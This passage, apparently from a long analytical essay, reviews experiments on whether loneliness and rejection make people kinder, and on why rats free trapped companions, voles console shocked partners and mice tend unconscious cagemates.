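In the same year, two of the same researchers, Roy Baumeister and Nathan DeWall, co-authored *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* (Maner et al., 2007), which reported results that seem to point the other way. In the first experiment, 56 students wrote about a time when others had rejected them, a time when others had accepted them, or what they had done the day before. They then rated their interest in a new service for making friends. Those who had written about rejection averaged 7.8 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.1 for acceptance and 5.1 for the previous day. In a second experiment, students told that they would end up alone were keener to do the next task with others.

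Wanting to meet people is affiliation, so these results are consistent with the social need but aren't evidence about kindness. The last two experiments measured how the students treated someone. Each student exchanged video messages with a partner, who then pulled out of a planned meeting. The experimenter told the student that the partner either did not want to meet them or had to leave for an unrelated reason. The student next played a manager who rated the creativity of a worker's drawing and paid the worker up to five dollars based on the rating. In the fifth experiment, managers had a chance of winning the unpaid money in a raffle. In the sixth, managers would share it, so generosity had a more definite cost.

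| Who received the money | Effect of rejection on the payment |
|---|---|
| The person who had rejected the student (fifth experiment) | Fell from $2.84 to $1.43 |
| A new partner (fifth experiment) | Rose among students with little fear of being judged, with no significant change among the fearful |
| A new partner the student expected to meet (sixth experiment) | Rose, but short of statistical significance |
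| A new partner the student did not expect to meet (sixth experiment) | Fell |

The sixth experiment comes close to directly testing the instrumental link, because the two groups of rejected students differed only in whether they expected to meet the person they paid. The students who expected a meeting paid significantly more. They also paid more than students who had not been rejected, and this difference came mainly from those with little fear of being judged, who presumably thought the meeting would go well. Both findings fit the idea that rejected people are generous when generosity might win them a companion.

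The samples were small, though. Judging by the test statistics, only about 21 of the 53 students expected a meeting, and the researchers divided these further by whether they had been rejected and how much they feared being judged. The payment also depended on a rating, and a rejected student hoping for a friend might honestly have thought the drawing was better, since an earlier experiment in the series had found that rejected students saw strangers' faces as friendlier. In that case, the payment would reflect admiration for the work, which is not quite the same as helping the person who made it.

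### Later tests of rejection

*Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion*, a review of later experiments, finds that excluded people often try to reconnect even when they have little chance of being accepted. They copy a new partner's movements more than other people do, and they mimic the smiles of strangers in photographs. Mimicry may make someone more likeable, but it takes almost no effort and does little for the other person.

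In experiments, people on average treat others worse after being rejected. *Testing effects of social rejection on aggressive and prosocial behavior* (Quarmley, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) combines published and unpublished experiments with 3,864 participants. Rejection increased aggression by 0.41 standard deviations in 19 studies and reduced prosocial behaviour by 0.59 in seven. In 15 studies that measured both, the shift towards aggression was 0.71.

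This result agrees with Twenge and colleagues and casts doubt on any general claim that rejection makes people kinder. It does not clearly refute Maner and colleagues, because an average can hide an effect that changes direction with the situation. Seven studies are also too few to show reliably which situations matter.

Gerber and Wheeler's *On being rejected*, an earlier meta-analysis of 88 studies, also found this change of direction. Rejection reduced people's sense of control more than their sense of belonging. When a task forced rejected people to choose between restoring one or the other, they behaved antisocially, apparently to regain control. If the task gave them no way to regain control, they behaved 1.21 standard deviations more prosocially than people who had not been rejected.

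A desire for control might explain why students in Maner and colleagues' research paid less to the person who had rejected them. But control alone does not explain why expecting a meeting mattered in the sixth experiment, because every manager had the same control over the partner's pay.

A more recent experiment also suggests that expectations matter. Ellwood (2022), in *Cynical people are less likely to respond with empathy and prosocial behavior*, reports that after being left out of a ball-tossing game by the other players, participants with a less cynical view of others showed more empathy and prosocial behaviour. People who think well of others have more reason to expect that kindness will lead to friendship. But they may be kinder for other reasons too, and concern for others may be part of what makes them less cynical.

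These experiments all test rejection, which differs from isolation. A student who learns that nobody wants to work with them has been insulted but may have plenty of friends to see that evening, while a person alone in a research station may not have been rejected by anyone. If rejected people become less generous, the cause may be anger or hurt rather than a lack of company. The cleanest test of the instrumental link would measure helping after isolation without rejection, which the ten-hour experiments did not do.

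### Whether lonely people help less

Studies of everyday loneliness avoid the artificial insult, but they cannot easily separate cause from effect. *Is loneliness linked to prosociality?*, by Malon, Gajos and Okruszek, combined 32 studies of 42,353 participants with an average age of about 25. Lonelier people were slightly less prosocial, with a correlation of −0.109 (95 percent confidence interval −0.183 to −0.034). Another version of the analysis, *Lonely and Selfish?* (2023), included 36 studies and found almost the same correlation, −0.118.

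A correlation of this size explains about 1 percent of the variation in prosociality. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 46.5 percent of the lonelier half of the population would be more helpful than the typical person, compared with 53.5 percent of the less lonely half. Loneliness is therefore a very weak predictor of how helpful someone is. This is evidence against both the idea that loneliness makes most people selfish and a strong version of the instrumental link, in which people help mainly because they need company.

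The correlation was somewhat stronger for helping in emergencies, at −0.202, but this came from only three studies, which used a questionnaire asking people how they usually behave. Malon and colleagues found few studies that observed what adults did, so part of the result may reflect lonely people's views of themselves.

Some of the association may also arise because helping reduces loneliness. *Prosociality as a means to buffer loneliness and strengthen well being* (2025) cites experiments in which acts of kindness immediately made people less lonely, and studies that link volunteering with lower loneliness, especially among older adults. If helping brings people company, those who help often will tend to be less lonely. This would produce a negative correlation between loneliness and helping even if loneliness had no effect on the wish to help, or if the instrumental link were true.

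Following the same people over time gives a better idea of which comes first. Live Science's *Lonely?* describes a study by John Cacioppo and colleagues of about 230 Chicago adults, aged 50 to 68 at the start, who answered questions every year from 2002 to 2013. People who were lonelier in one year tended to be more self-centred the next, even after the researchers allowed for depression. But being self-centred is not the same as failing to help others, and another change in a person's life could have affected both their loneliness and their self-centredness.

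Other studies find that lonely people are more willing to help, at least in some circumstances. In an experiment with 80 American students, *White-Knuckled Prosociality* found that lonelier students more often chose to make a physical effort both to earn someone else a reward and to spare them a punishment. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because the students had to do the work.

An audience may matter as well. *Does Loneliness Necessarily Lead to a Decrease in Prosocial Behavior?* (Huang, Liu and Liu, 2016) surveyed 305 Chinese adults. Lonelier people reported less of every kind of helping except helping in public. In a second study of 177 adults, lonely women said they were more willing to help when others could see them, but lonely men did not. Helping in public could earn the approval of several people at once, so the women's answers fit the instrumental link. The link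 does not explain why only women showed the effect, and saying one would help is weak evidence of actually helping.

### Why lonely people watch for threats

Cacioppo's explanation for the self-centredness starts with the dangers of being alone. A person in a group can rely on others to notice an attacker and to help fight it off. Someone alone has to do both, so it makes sense for them to be more easily alarmed.

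Suppose that being cautious takes 5 units of effort, and that an unnoticed threat would do harm equal to 20 units to someone in a group, because the others would limit the damage. Caution is then worthwhile only if the chance of a threat is above 5/20, or 25 percent. If the same threat would do harm equal to 100 units to a person on their own, caution is worthwhile once the chance is above 5 percent. The isolated person should therefore treat many more situations as dangerous, and most of these will turn out to be harmless.

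The calculation leaves out that keeping away from a stranger also means giving up a possible friend, and a lonely person has more to gain from a friend than someone with plenty of company. Isolation therefore makes it more harmful both to trust the wrong person and to avoid the right one. Cacioppo accepts that loneliness motivates people both to avoid others and to seek them out, but the evolutionary argument does not establish which motive should be stronger.

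The evidence that lonely people are watchful is stronger than the evidence for why this watchfulness evolved. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* (Mavrych, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who have been lonely for a long time are more alert to social threats and tend to read ambiguous behaviour as hostile. Their amygdala responds more strongly to negative social signals, and their reward regions respond less when an interaction goes well. If they also find pleasant company less rewarding, meeting people may do little to correct their expectation of hostility.

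Loneliness can become a cycle. A person who expects rejection may read a colleague's distracted greeting as dislike and answer coldly. The colleague then has a real reason to keep away, and the lonely person feels they were right. Loneliness may have begun as a signal to seek company, but after enough of these encounters it makes company harder to find.

The isolated females that Grammer and colleagues studied look like an animal version of this, since they approached the other mouse when it was facing away and froze when they faced it. But those mice had spent their adolescence alone, so they may have missed the experience that teaches a mouse how to behave with others. Most lonely adults have had that kind of experience.

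### What the chance of acceptance explains

With Cacioppo's account, the instrumental link can explain why deprivation often fails to make people kinder. Lonely people may value company more but see less chance of winning it, so a high need and a low p could roughly cancel out, which would be consistent with a correlation near zero. This explanation also fits the findings that people who were less afraid of being judged responded more generously, and that rejected students gave more when they were going to meet the recipient.

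*Positive attitudes and negative expectations in lonely individuals*, a survey analysis that measured both expectations and willingness to help, poses a problem for this explanation. Lonelier people thought others were less fair and less trustworthy, as Cacioppo would predict, but they also said they were slightly more willing to help others and support those close to them. If they helped mainly to win acceptance, their low expectations should have discouraged them. All these associations were tiny, and people may hope to be liked even by those they do not trust, but the result does not easily fit the instrumental link.

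The instrumental link also only partly explains Twenge and colleagues' results. Giving to a student fund is unlikely to win anyone a friend, so the link gives excluded students no reason to donate more than the others. But it does not explain why they donated less, since the others had no better prospect of making a friend by donating.

The same difficulty appears more clearly in the sixth experiment by Maner and colleagues. When no meeting would follow, p was close to zero for everyone. On the instrumental link, rejection should then have made no difference, because needing company is no reason to bid for it when the bid can't succeed. But rejected students paid their partners less than the other students did. The students who had not been rejected also paid no less to a partner they would never meet than to one they would. Some of that money was fair pay for the drawing, and with so few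 students a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the hope of company was probably not what made them pay a stranger properly.

The chance of acceptance therefore helps explain when a rejected person becomes more generous. It does not explain the ordinary decency people show before anyone rejects them, or why rejection reduces it. Twenge and colleagues' finding about empathy suggests that rejection reduces people's concern for others, which the instrumental link leaves out.

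## Rats that free trapped companions

When a person helps a stranger, researchers can't easily rule out that the person hopes for something in return, even if only approval. They have more control over what a rat gains by freeing a trapped companion, because they can decide whether the two can then meet. If rats help only to get company, they should not free a companion when a barrier will keep the two apart. This control makes the trapped-rat experiments the most direct animal test of the instrumental link.

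### Opening the door for a cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) introduced the task in *Helping a cagemate in need*. They shut one rat in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam freely outside. The tube opened only from the outside, and the free rat had to push hard enough to tip the door over. Nobody trained the rats to do this. If a rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway so that the trapped rat could get out, because in earlier trials some rats that kept failing had given up. Only doors that the free rat opened before then counted.

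Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats became "openers". They took about a week to learn to open the door, and by the end they freed their cagemate within minutes of entering the arena. At first they opened the door in various ways and froze when it fell. Later they used the same technique each time and no longer froze, which suggests they were opening it on purpose.

Few rats opened a tube with no cagemate inside. One of eight became an opener when the tube held a toy rat, and two of 20 did when it was empty. Two of 12 became openers when the tube was empty but a cagemate was visible behind a perforated screen. So having a companion nearby does not simply make rats restless enough to knock the door over. But this last control does not test whether rats open the door for company, because opening the empty tube would not have brought the cagemate any closer.

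The team also gave nine rats two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. After the first few days, the rats opened both equally quickly. Six other rats, given a tube of chocolate and an empty tube, opened the chocolate sooner. Rats with a cagemate to free ate 3.5 chips on average, compared with 4.8 for those without one, and the freed cagemate ate the rest. The rats could have eaten all the chocolate before freeing their cagemates, since they had eaten more than seven chips in one meal before the experiment.

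Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats value freeing a cagemate about as much as chocolate. However, freeing a cagemate also gives the rat company, and this experiment cannot show whether the rat valued the release or the company. A rat that wanted company badly enough might accept losing a chocolate chip or two to get it.

### The social-contact explanation

To test whether contact was the reward, the team changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena. For about a month, each of nine rats could open a tube that held a cagemate, and for about another month, an empty tube. The order varied between rats. They kept opening the door for a cagemate but eventually stopped opening the empty tube.

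The weakness of this test is that all nine rats had already spent 12 days learning that opening the door brought a companion out to meet them. In 2014 the psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues tried the same thing with rats that had no such experience. As Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, a later paper from Silberberg's group, report, these rats did not keep opening the tube when the trapped rat could escape only to a more distant chamber. Nugroho and colleagues cite a similar result from *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*

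When Silberberg's team then allowed the rats to meet, the free rats learned to open the door. They kept opening it for 27 more sessions after the researchers separated the rats again, and they kept touching it even when this no longer freed the trapped rat. A rat that has once met a companion by opening a door may therefore continue for a long time without further reward. This makes the month of helping in the 2011 experiment much weaker evidence of concern than it first seems.

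Habit does not fully explain the door-opening, though, because the rats in the 2011 study stopped opening the tube when it was empty. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door before any rat was inside. These rats also opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than when the tube was empty. A supporter of the social-contact explanation can reply that seeing the cagemate reminds a rat of past meetings.

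Two later experiments separated the desire to help from the desire for company by offering company without any need to help. Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Does a rat free a trapped rat due to empathy*, gave six rats a choice between two boxes in a maze. Entering one box released a rat from a tube. The rats preferred this box to an empty one, but showed no preference when the other box held a rat in an unlocked tube. Both boxes then offered company, so if the rats had cared about the trapped rat's release, they should have preferred to free it. With only six rats, however, the experiment could have missed a modest preference.

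Heslin and Brown (2021) let 19 male rats choose among three chambers once a day for 24 days. One chamber held a rat in a restraining tube, another held a rat that could move about, and the third was empty. When the choosing rat entered the chamber with the tube, an experimenter immediately opened the tube with a pulley. In both occupied chambers, the choosing rat could make contact with the other rat through a grid for one minute.

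| Chamber chosen | First 12 days | Last 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rat that could move about | 47.6% | 41.4% |
| Rat in a restraining tube | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Empty | 22.7% | 31.8% |

In the last 12 days, none of the 19 rats chose the restrained rat more often than both other options. Heslin and Brown take this as support for the social-contact explanation. However, if only contact mattered, the two occupied chambers should have been about equally attractive. The rats instead significantly preferred the one whose occupant didn't need help. They may have wanted to avoid signs of distress, or disliked the short wait while the restrained rat climbed out of its tube.

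Concern for the other rat was also less likely to show in this experiment than in the original task. The other rats were all strangers. The experimenter released them, so a rat might not have connected its own choice with the other's escape. Still, the release followed every time, and 24 days should have been long enough for the rat to notice.

The social contact that rats seek need not be friendly. In comments that eLife published on another rat-release experiment, a reviewer pointed out that rats will work for the chance to fight as well as to play. So a rat that opens a door to reach another may not be trying to help it.

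### Whether the tube distresses a rat

Nugroho and colleagues raise an even more basic objection, that the trapped rat may not be upset. If it isn't, its companion cannot be opening the tube in response to its distress. Rats dig burrows, and a tube may feel like one. In an earlier experiment they describe, rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in. The rats pressed it sooner as the sessions went on, as animals do for a reward.

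The group's own tests used hamsters and rats. Hamsters that had never been locked in a tube liked being in one. A camera photographed each of them 120 times in a 20-minute session, and on average 44 photographs showed the hamster inside. Eight other hamsters had been locked in the tube for 15 minutes on each of the four previous days. They appeared inside it in only eight photographs, slightly fewer than the ten or so expected by chance, given the tube's size.

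In the rat experiment, eight rats spent 18 minutes or more locked in the tube in each of several sessions, while eight others could come and go. When all were later free to explore, the previously locked rats spent about 18 percent of their time in the tube and the others about 38 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and both figures were well above the 6.6 percent expected by chance. But the previously locked rats took significantly longer to enter the tube, averaging 53 seconds compared with 18 for the others.

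Nugroho and colleagues conclude that being locked in the tube does not distress rodents. Their results do show that rats are not terrified of the tube afterwards. But comparing the rats' behaviour with chance is a poor test, because a rat in a bare tub has good reason to shelter in any tube. It is fairer to compare them with animals that had never been locked in. By that comparison, being locked in seems to have made the tube less attractive, clearly so for the hamsters. Nugroho and colleagues suggest that the animals had become bored with it.

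An animal can also like a place and still dislike being shut in it, just as a person may be happy to spend an evening in their bedroom but upset to find the door locked from the outside. The rats in this experiment were also alone, whereas a trapped rat in the helping task can see and smell a companion that it cannot reach.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found some signs of distress. Ultrasonic alarm calls appeared in about 15 percent of the recordings made with a trapped cagemate, compared with 3 to 5 percent in the control conditions. On the first day, the trapped rat made the calls in 90 percent of the recordings that contained them, and the team could not identify the caller in the rest. Nugroho and colleagues doubt that such calls reliably indicate distress, and cite a study in which more alarm calls were associated with less action by the free rat.

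In that study, the researchers first used a cylinder so small that the rat inside could not turn around. The trapped rat was unmistakably distressed. It struggled, urinated and defecated. The free rats never pressed the lever that would have released it, and they avoided the cylinder altogether. Strong distress in another rat seems to drive rats away. This result is compatible with Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues' earlier argument that an animal overwhelmed by another's distress may be unable to help. But it means we cannot expect helping to increase steadily with the victim's need.

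### A companion standing in water

Another version of the task does not use the tube. *Rats Forgo Treats to Rescue a Distressed Cage Mate*, Engelking's article for Discover magazine, describes an early form in which a wall with a small door separated a dry rat from a soaked one. Heslin and Brown point to follow-up experiments suggesting that the dry rats opened the door because they liked company and the water.

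In *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, Cox and Reichel (2019) removed company as a reward for helping. One rat stands in water while its cagemate sits on a dry platform with a chain. Pulling the chain opens a door that lets the wet rat into a dry compartment separate from the helper's. The helper gets neither company nor access to the water. They report that rats learned to pull the chain and still did so when tested again later.

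Cox, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal, affective, and sensory correlates of targeted helping behavior*, repeated this with 21 pairs of males and 21 pairs of females. The water was ten centimetres deep, and each pair had two trials a day for ten days. Helpers of both sexes pulled the chain sooner as the days went on. Each trial lasted five minutes whether or not the helper pulled the chain, so pulling it did not get the helper back to its cagemate any sooner.

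These helpers learned to pull the chain even though pulling it had never brought them into contact with their companion. This result answers the objection from 2014 that rats free others at a distance only after they have learned to expect contact. It does not explain why Silberberg's rats failed to learn. Water may upset a rat more than the tube does, or a chain may be easier to learn than a door that opens at the far end of a tube. Laboratories also differ in ways they often leave out of their papers. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 studies and found that many did not fully describe the animals, their housing or the procedure.

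The helpers did not need to see the rat in the water. In another eight pairs of each sex, the researchers painted the divider black, and the helpers still became faster at pulling the chain. They may have been responding to sounds or smells. Early in training, distress calls made up a larger share of calls from females in the water than from males. By the last days, there were fewer distress calls, but the helpers were pulling the chain faster than ever. They were therefore probably not pulling it only to silence the calls, although by then it may have become a habit.

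In the 2019 experiments, rats pulled the chain less consistently when their companion was present but not in the water. Without this control, one could argue that the rats simply enjoyed making a door open.

Cox and Reichel found that rats worked less hard to help a companion they could not join than to gain social contact. Rats will evidently help without contact, but contact gives them another reason to help.

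### Releasing a rat behind a divider

Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), with Ben-Ami Bartal as senior researcher, returned to the trapped-rat task in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*. A clear divider with holes near the bottom now split the arena in two, so when the free rat opened the tube, the trapped rat came out on the other side. Unlike the nine rats in 2011, these rats had not first learned the task with contact.

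The first group were male rats of an albino strain called Sprague Dawley. Each had 12 daily sessions with the same tube, which held a cagemate, a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, or nothing.

| What the tube held | Rats that became openers |
|---|---|
| A cagemate | 5 of 8 |
| A stranger of another strain | 4 of 8 |
| Nothing | 0 of 8 |

If the contents of the tube made no difference, a split as uneven as nine of 16 against none of eight would occur only about one time in a hundred, so the rats were probably responding to the animal inside. In a second group, of male and female Long-Evans rats, 31 of 56 became openers. This group had no empty-tube condition, so the evidence that the trapped rat mattered comes mainly from the first 24 animals.

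The rats could still see and smell each other through the divider, and a released rat could have come up to the holes. But on average the two rats were farther apart after the door opened than before, so a free rat that wanted to be close to the other would have done better to leave the door shut. In the mouse experiments, living behind a perforated divider did little or nothing to satisfy the need for company.

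Ruzal and colleagues found that about 56 percent of the rats that had another rat to free became openers, compared with roughly 70 percent in the original task. They infer that contact provides part of the motivation. The comparison is weak, because the rate varies even when contact is possible. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025) let the rats meet afterwards, and only 14 of 32 became openers.

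Nobody knows whether the rats that did not open the tube did not want to help or did not work out how. In the first session of Hazani and colleagues' experiment, these rats spent about as much time around the tube as the rats that later opened it. They gave up more over the following days, but failing to open the tube could explain that as easily as a lack of interest.

The number of openers also depends on the definition, and Ruzal and colleagues give two. In their results, an opener is a rat that released the trapped rat in at least a third of the sessions, while in their methods it is one that did so consistently on the last three days. In the individual records, rats freeing cagemates became faster and more reliable over the 12 days, but those freeing strangers did not.

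### Making rats less sociable

If rats free others to get company, making company less attractive should make them less likely to open the door. Ruzal and colleagues tested this by inhibiting the nucleus accumbens, the reward region where dopamine rises when an isolated mouse rejoins a cagemate. In earlier work, the region was active during the ordinary task, but in rats tested with the divider it was no more active than in undisturbed rats.

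The team used chemogenetics to inhibit the region in two sets of eight male rats. Both sets did the ordinary version of the task, with no divider, so the rats could meet once the door was open. The first set had already learned to open the door, except for one rat, which the team excluded. Inhibition did not significantly change how often or how fast these rats opened it. But it did not significantly reduce their friendly contact with the freed rat either, so the result is weak evidence on whether the two motives are separate.

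The other set received the drug while they were learning, on days one, three and five. In the ten minutes after the door opened, they spent less time sniffing and following the freed rat on day three, with the drug, than on day two, without it. Five of the eight still became openers, and they opened the door faster over the sessions.

Ruzal and colleagues conclude that the nucleus accumbens supports friendly contact but that rats can help without it. Their evidence fits this but is thin. The region was working normally on nine of the 12 days, so the rats could have learned then. The second and third days also differed in more than the drug, because the rats had no injection on the second day and had one more day of experience by the third. And with only eight rats, the team could easily have missed a moderate drop in helping.

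An experiment by Hazani and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and its drug treatment lasted throughout the task. They used chemogenetics to make the hypothalamic oxytocin neurons of 12 male rats sensitive to an inhibiting drug, then gave some of the rats the drug before every session and the others a dummy injection. Inhibiting the neurons made the rats less sociable but did not significantly reduce helping, though the groups were again small. In mice, oxytocin neurons help build up the need for company during isolation, so the experiment comes close to testing whether lowering the social need reduces helping.

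Together, the two experiments are some evidence that social need and the motive to help are separate drives. They would be more convincing with the divider in place, because in the ordinary task a rat has two possible reasons to open the door, and removing one may leave the other strong enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Living together and helping

Sociability and helping still tend to go together. In Hazani and colleagues' main experiment, the pairs in which one rat freed the other had spent more time interacting before the test began. This fits the instrumental link, since rats that enjoy each other's company have more to gain from opening the door. But it also fits the developmental link, which also predicts that closer companions will be more willing to help.

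The best evidence that living together affects helping comes from *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014). Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested Sprague Dawley rats in the ordinary task, where the pair could meet afterwards. Most freed strangers of their own strain, but only four of 16 freed strangers of the black-and-white Long-Evans strain. Of 12 rats that had lived with one Long-Evans rat for two weeks, eight freed Long-Evans rats they had never met.

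The team then had Long-Evans mothers raise Sprague Dawley pups from birth. As adults, five of eight of these pups freed Long-Evans strangers, but only one of another eight freed a stranger of its own strain. So rats help the kind of rat they have lived with, and are not born with a preference for helping their own kind.

This looks like the developmental link, in which a rat learns through company whom to care about. But the rats may have learned only whose company they like. When the trapped rat was from an unfamiliar strain, the free rats often fought with it once it was out, so they had reason to leave the door shut even if seeing it trapped bothered them.

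The divider experiment supports this less flattering interpretation. When the rats could not meet, about as many freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain as freed cagemates. If living together made rats care about one strain and not another, the preference should have remained when contact was impossible. The comparison is only suggestive because it spans separate studies, and the difference between four openers out of eight with the divider and four out of 16 without it could easily be due to chance. However, the second group in 2026, which included 24 rats facing strangers, also showed no preference for cagemates.

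### Which explanations survive

Interest in the tube or its door cannot explain most of the rats' helping, because so few rats opened an empty tube. Such interest may explain some rescue-like behaviour in other species, as *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* concludes.

Three other explanations are more serious. The rat may want company. It may be concerned for the other rat. Or the other's distress may upset it, and it may act to relieve its own discomfort. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues left the last possibility open in 2011, when they concluded that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The table shows what each motive would predict if it were the only one.

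| Design | Company | Relief of own distress | Concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New helper can free a companion but not join it | Does not learn | Learns | Learns | Failed in 2014; succeeded in the water task and in about half the rats with a divider |
| Helper chooses between a trapped rat and a free one | No preference | Frees the trapped rat or avoids it | Frees the trapped rat | No preference, or preferred the free rat |
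| Helper can leave instead | Stays and helps | Helps less | Stays and helps | Helped less |
| A drug makes the helper less sociable | Helps less | No change | No change | No significant change, in small groups |

Heslin and Brown describe an experiment in which rats that could escape from the arena freed fewer trapped companions and took longer to do so. We would expect this if the rats wanted to get away from the trapped rat's distress, but rats also dislike bright, open spaces and may have been escaping from the arena itself.

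Rats in two laboratories learned to free trapped companions without contact and without ever having had contact as a reward. This is the clearest counterexample so far to the strong form of the instrumental link, in which helping is always an attempt to get company. Company does seem to be one motive among others, since rats work harder when they can get it and readily visit a companion that needs no help.

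The best explanation for the results is that rats help to relieve their own distress. This explains why they help across a divider and why they stay away from a rat that is struggling violently. Drug experiments also support this explanation. According to *helping behavior in rats* (2018), a book chapter on this research, rats stop opening the door when given a benzodiazepine, a drug that reduces anxiety. Apparently, a calm rat has less reason to act. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a review, suggests instead that the drug reduces the rat's sympathy for its partner. Both interpretations are possible, because concern for others may also depend on being upset by what is happening to them.

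Rats may therefore free trapped companions out of concern, but this is unproven. The strongest evidence against it comes from the choice experiments, in which rats could easily free the trapped animal but usually went elsewhere. However, those rats were mostly choosing among strangers, and nobody has reported the same test with one cagemate in the tube and another outside it.

None of these experiments varied how much company the helpers had beforehand, although doing so would test the instrumental link most directly. Researchers could keep some helpers alone for several days and house others in groups, then test half of each set with a divider and half without. If rats help to get company, isolation should make them open the door more often when they can meet the other rat, but make no difference when they cannot.

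To distinguish concern from relief, the researchers could give the helper a dark, comfortable place where it could no longer see, hear or smell the trapped rat. A rat that only wanted to ease its own distress could go there without opening the tube. If it regularly opened the tube first, even when a divider would keep the two rats apart afterwards, concern would be a much more plausible explanation.

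## Animals that comfort and revive others

Rats have to learn how to free a trapped companion, but animals can comfort each other without training. Prairie voles and mice groom companions that have just had a bad experience, and mice also tend unconscious companions. Many researchers trace this behaviour to the care mammals give their young. If they are right, kindness may have a source other than the need for company, since a mother warms and feeds her pups whether or not she lacks company.

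### Voles that groom a shocked partner

Consolation is comforting contact with an animal in distress. Researchers had seen it in great apes, elephants and members of the dog and crow families, and some thought it required advanced intelligence. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) looked for it in two closely related vole species. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and both parents raise the pups. Meadow voles mate with several partners, and the mother cares for the pups alone and for a shorter time.

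Researchers separated two prairie voles that lived together. One of them then either sat alone or heard five tones over 24 minutes, each paired with a light shock to the feet. Its partner did not witness this. When the two met again, the partner groomed it sooner and for longer if it had been shocked than if it had only been away. Meadow voles groomed their partners no differently in the two cases.

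Twelve pairs of prairie voles went through both kinds of separation. The observers were without their partners both times, and only the partner's experience differed. The need for company therefore does not explain the extra grooming, though it could explain why a vole greets a returning partner.

The contact also helped the partner. Voles that rested alone for five minutes after being shocked then avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze, a common sign of anxiety in rodents. Those that spent the five minutes with the observer behaved like voles that had not been shocked.

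Observers seemed to catch their partner's distress. They froze when the partner froze at the tone, though the tone meant nothing to them. When a clear barrier with holes kept the two apart, the observer's level of the stress hormone corticosterone rose. Across nine pairs, the partner's level accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the observer's level, compared with less than 1 percent across 11 pairs after an ordinary separation. Burkett and colleagues see this matching as evidence of a simple form of empathy. Observers comforted mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates, but not strangers.

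Injecting a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain abolished the extra grooming without changing how much the voles normally groomed each other. The team then looked for where oxytocin acted. The anterior cingulate cortex, which other researchers have linked to empathy in people, was more active in observers near a shocked partner, even when a barrier prevented grooming. Blocking the receptors there abolished consolation, while blocking them in the neighbouring prelimbic cortex had no effect.

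So ordinary affiliation can continue when consolation stops, as we would expect if the two come from separate drives. But the drug may have kept the observers from noticing the distress, sharing it or acting on it, and the experiment does not show which.

### The amygdala and the grooming of distressed mice

In *Neural control of affiliative touch in prosocial interaction*, Wu, Dang and colleagues (2021) found that mice, too, groom a partner more after it has received foot shocks. Both the 15 males and the 10 females tested did this, the males more so. The smell of a distressed mouse was enough to prompt grooming. However, eight males whose partners had been repeatedly restrained over a longer period groomed them no more than eight controls did, so mice may respond to a recent fright but not to lasting stress.

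The researchers traced the behaviour to the medial amygdala, a region that responds to social smells. When they silenced neurons there that carry the marker Tac1, seven males groomed their distressed partners less. Activating the inhibitory neurons among these cells made mice groom even unstressed partners, though they groomed shocked ones more. Stimulating only the fibres that run from these cells to the medial preoptic area also made mice groom their partners, in a comparison of six mice with six controls.

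Stimulating nearby cells in the amygdala can cause aggression. When the team stimulated a broader group of inhibitory neurons in three males, the mice groomed a stressed cagemate for an average of 5.3 seconds out of 15 and never attacked it. With an unfamiliar intruder, they groomed for 2.3 seconds and attacked for 3.3 seconds. Stimulating only the inhibitory neurons that lack the Tac1 marker led mostly to attacks.

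### Mice that tend an unconscious companion

A mouse gets much less company from an unconscious cagemate than from a frightened one. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how mice responded to a cagemate under anaesthesia. They sniffed and groomed it at first, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue, and stopped when it began to move again.

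According to Smithsonian magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions*, mice pulled an unconscious companion's tongue in more than half of cases. When the researchers put a harmless object in the unconscious animal's mouth, tongue-pulling removed it 80 percent of the time. Tongue-pulling also widened the airway, and the anaesthetised mice woke sooner.

Lambert (2025) reports in *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* that mice spent much more time with an unconscious cagemate than with an active mouse when they could approach either. A mouse might try to wake a cagemate because it wants its company back, but the choice of the unconscious mouse weakens this explanation, since the active mouse was already available as a companion.

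Curiosity is harder to rule out. The team repeated the test over five days and found that the mice tended the unconscious animal slightly more as the novelty should have been wearing off. Peggy Mason, who worked on the original trapped-rat experiments, told Lambert that the mice might need longer to get used to it. Mason also pointed out that a person who picks up $20 that someone else dropped benefits without anyone having helped them. Similarly, tongue-pulling could benefit the unconscious mouse without the other mouse intending it to.

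Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, explain how a mouse could help an anaesthetised one wake sooner. They pinched the tongue, back or hind paw of anaesthetised mice, and only the tongue pinch made the mice recover significantly sooner. Nerve cells connect the tongue directly to a brainstem region that promotes waking. A mouse that bites at an unresponsive mouse's face out of curiosity would therefore tend to wake it.

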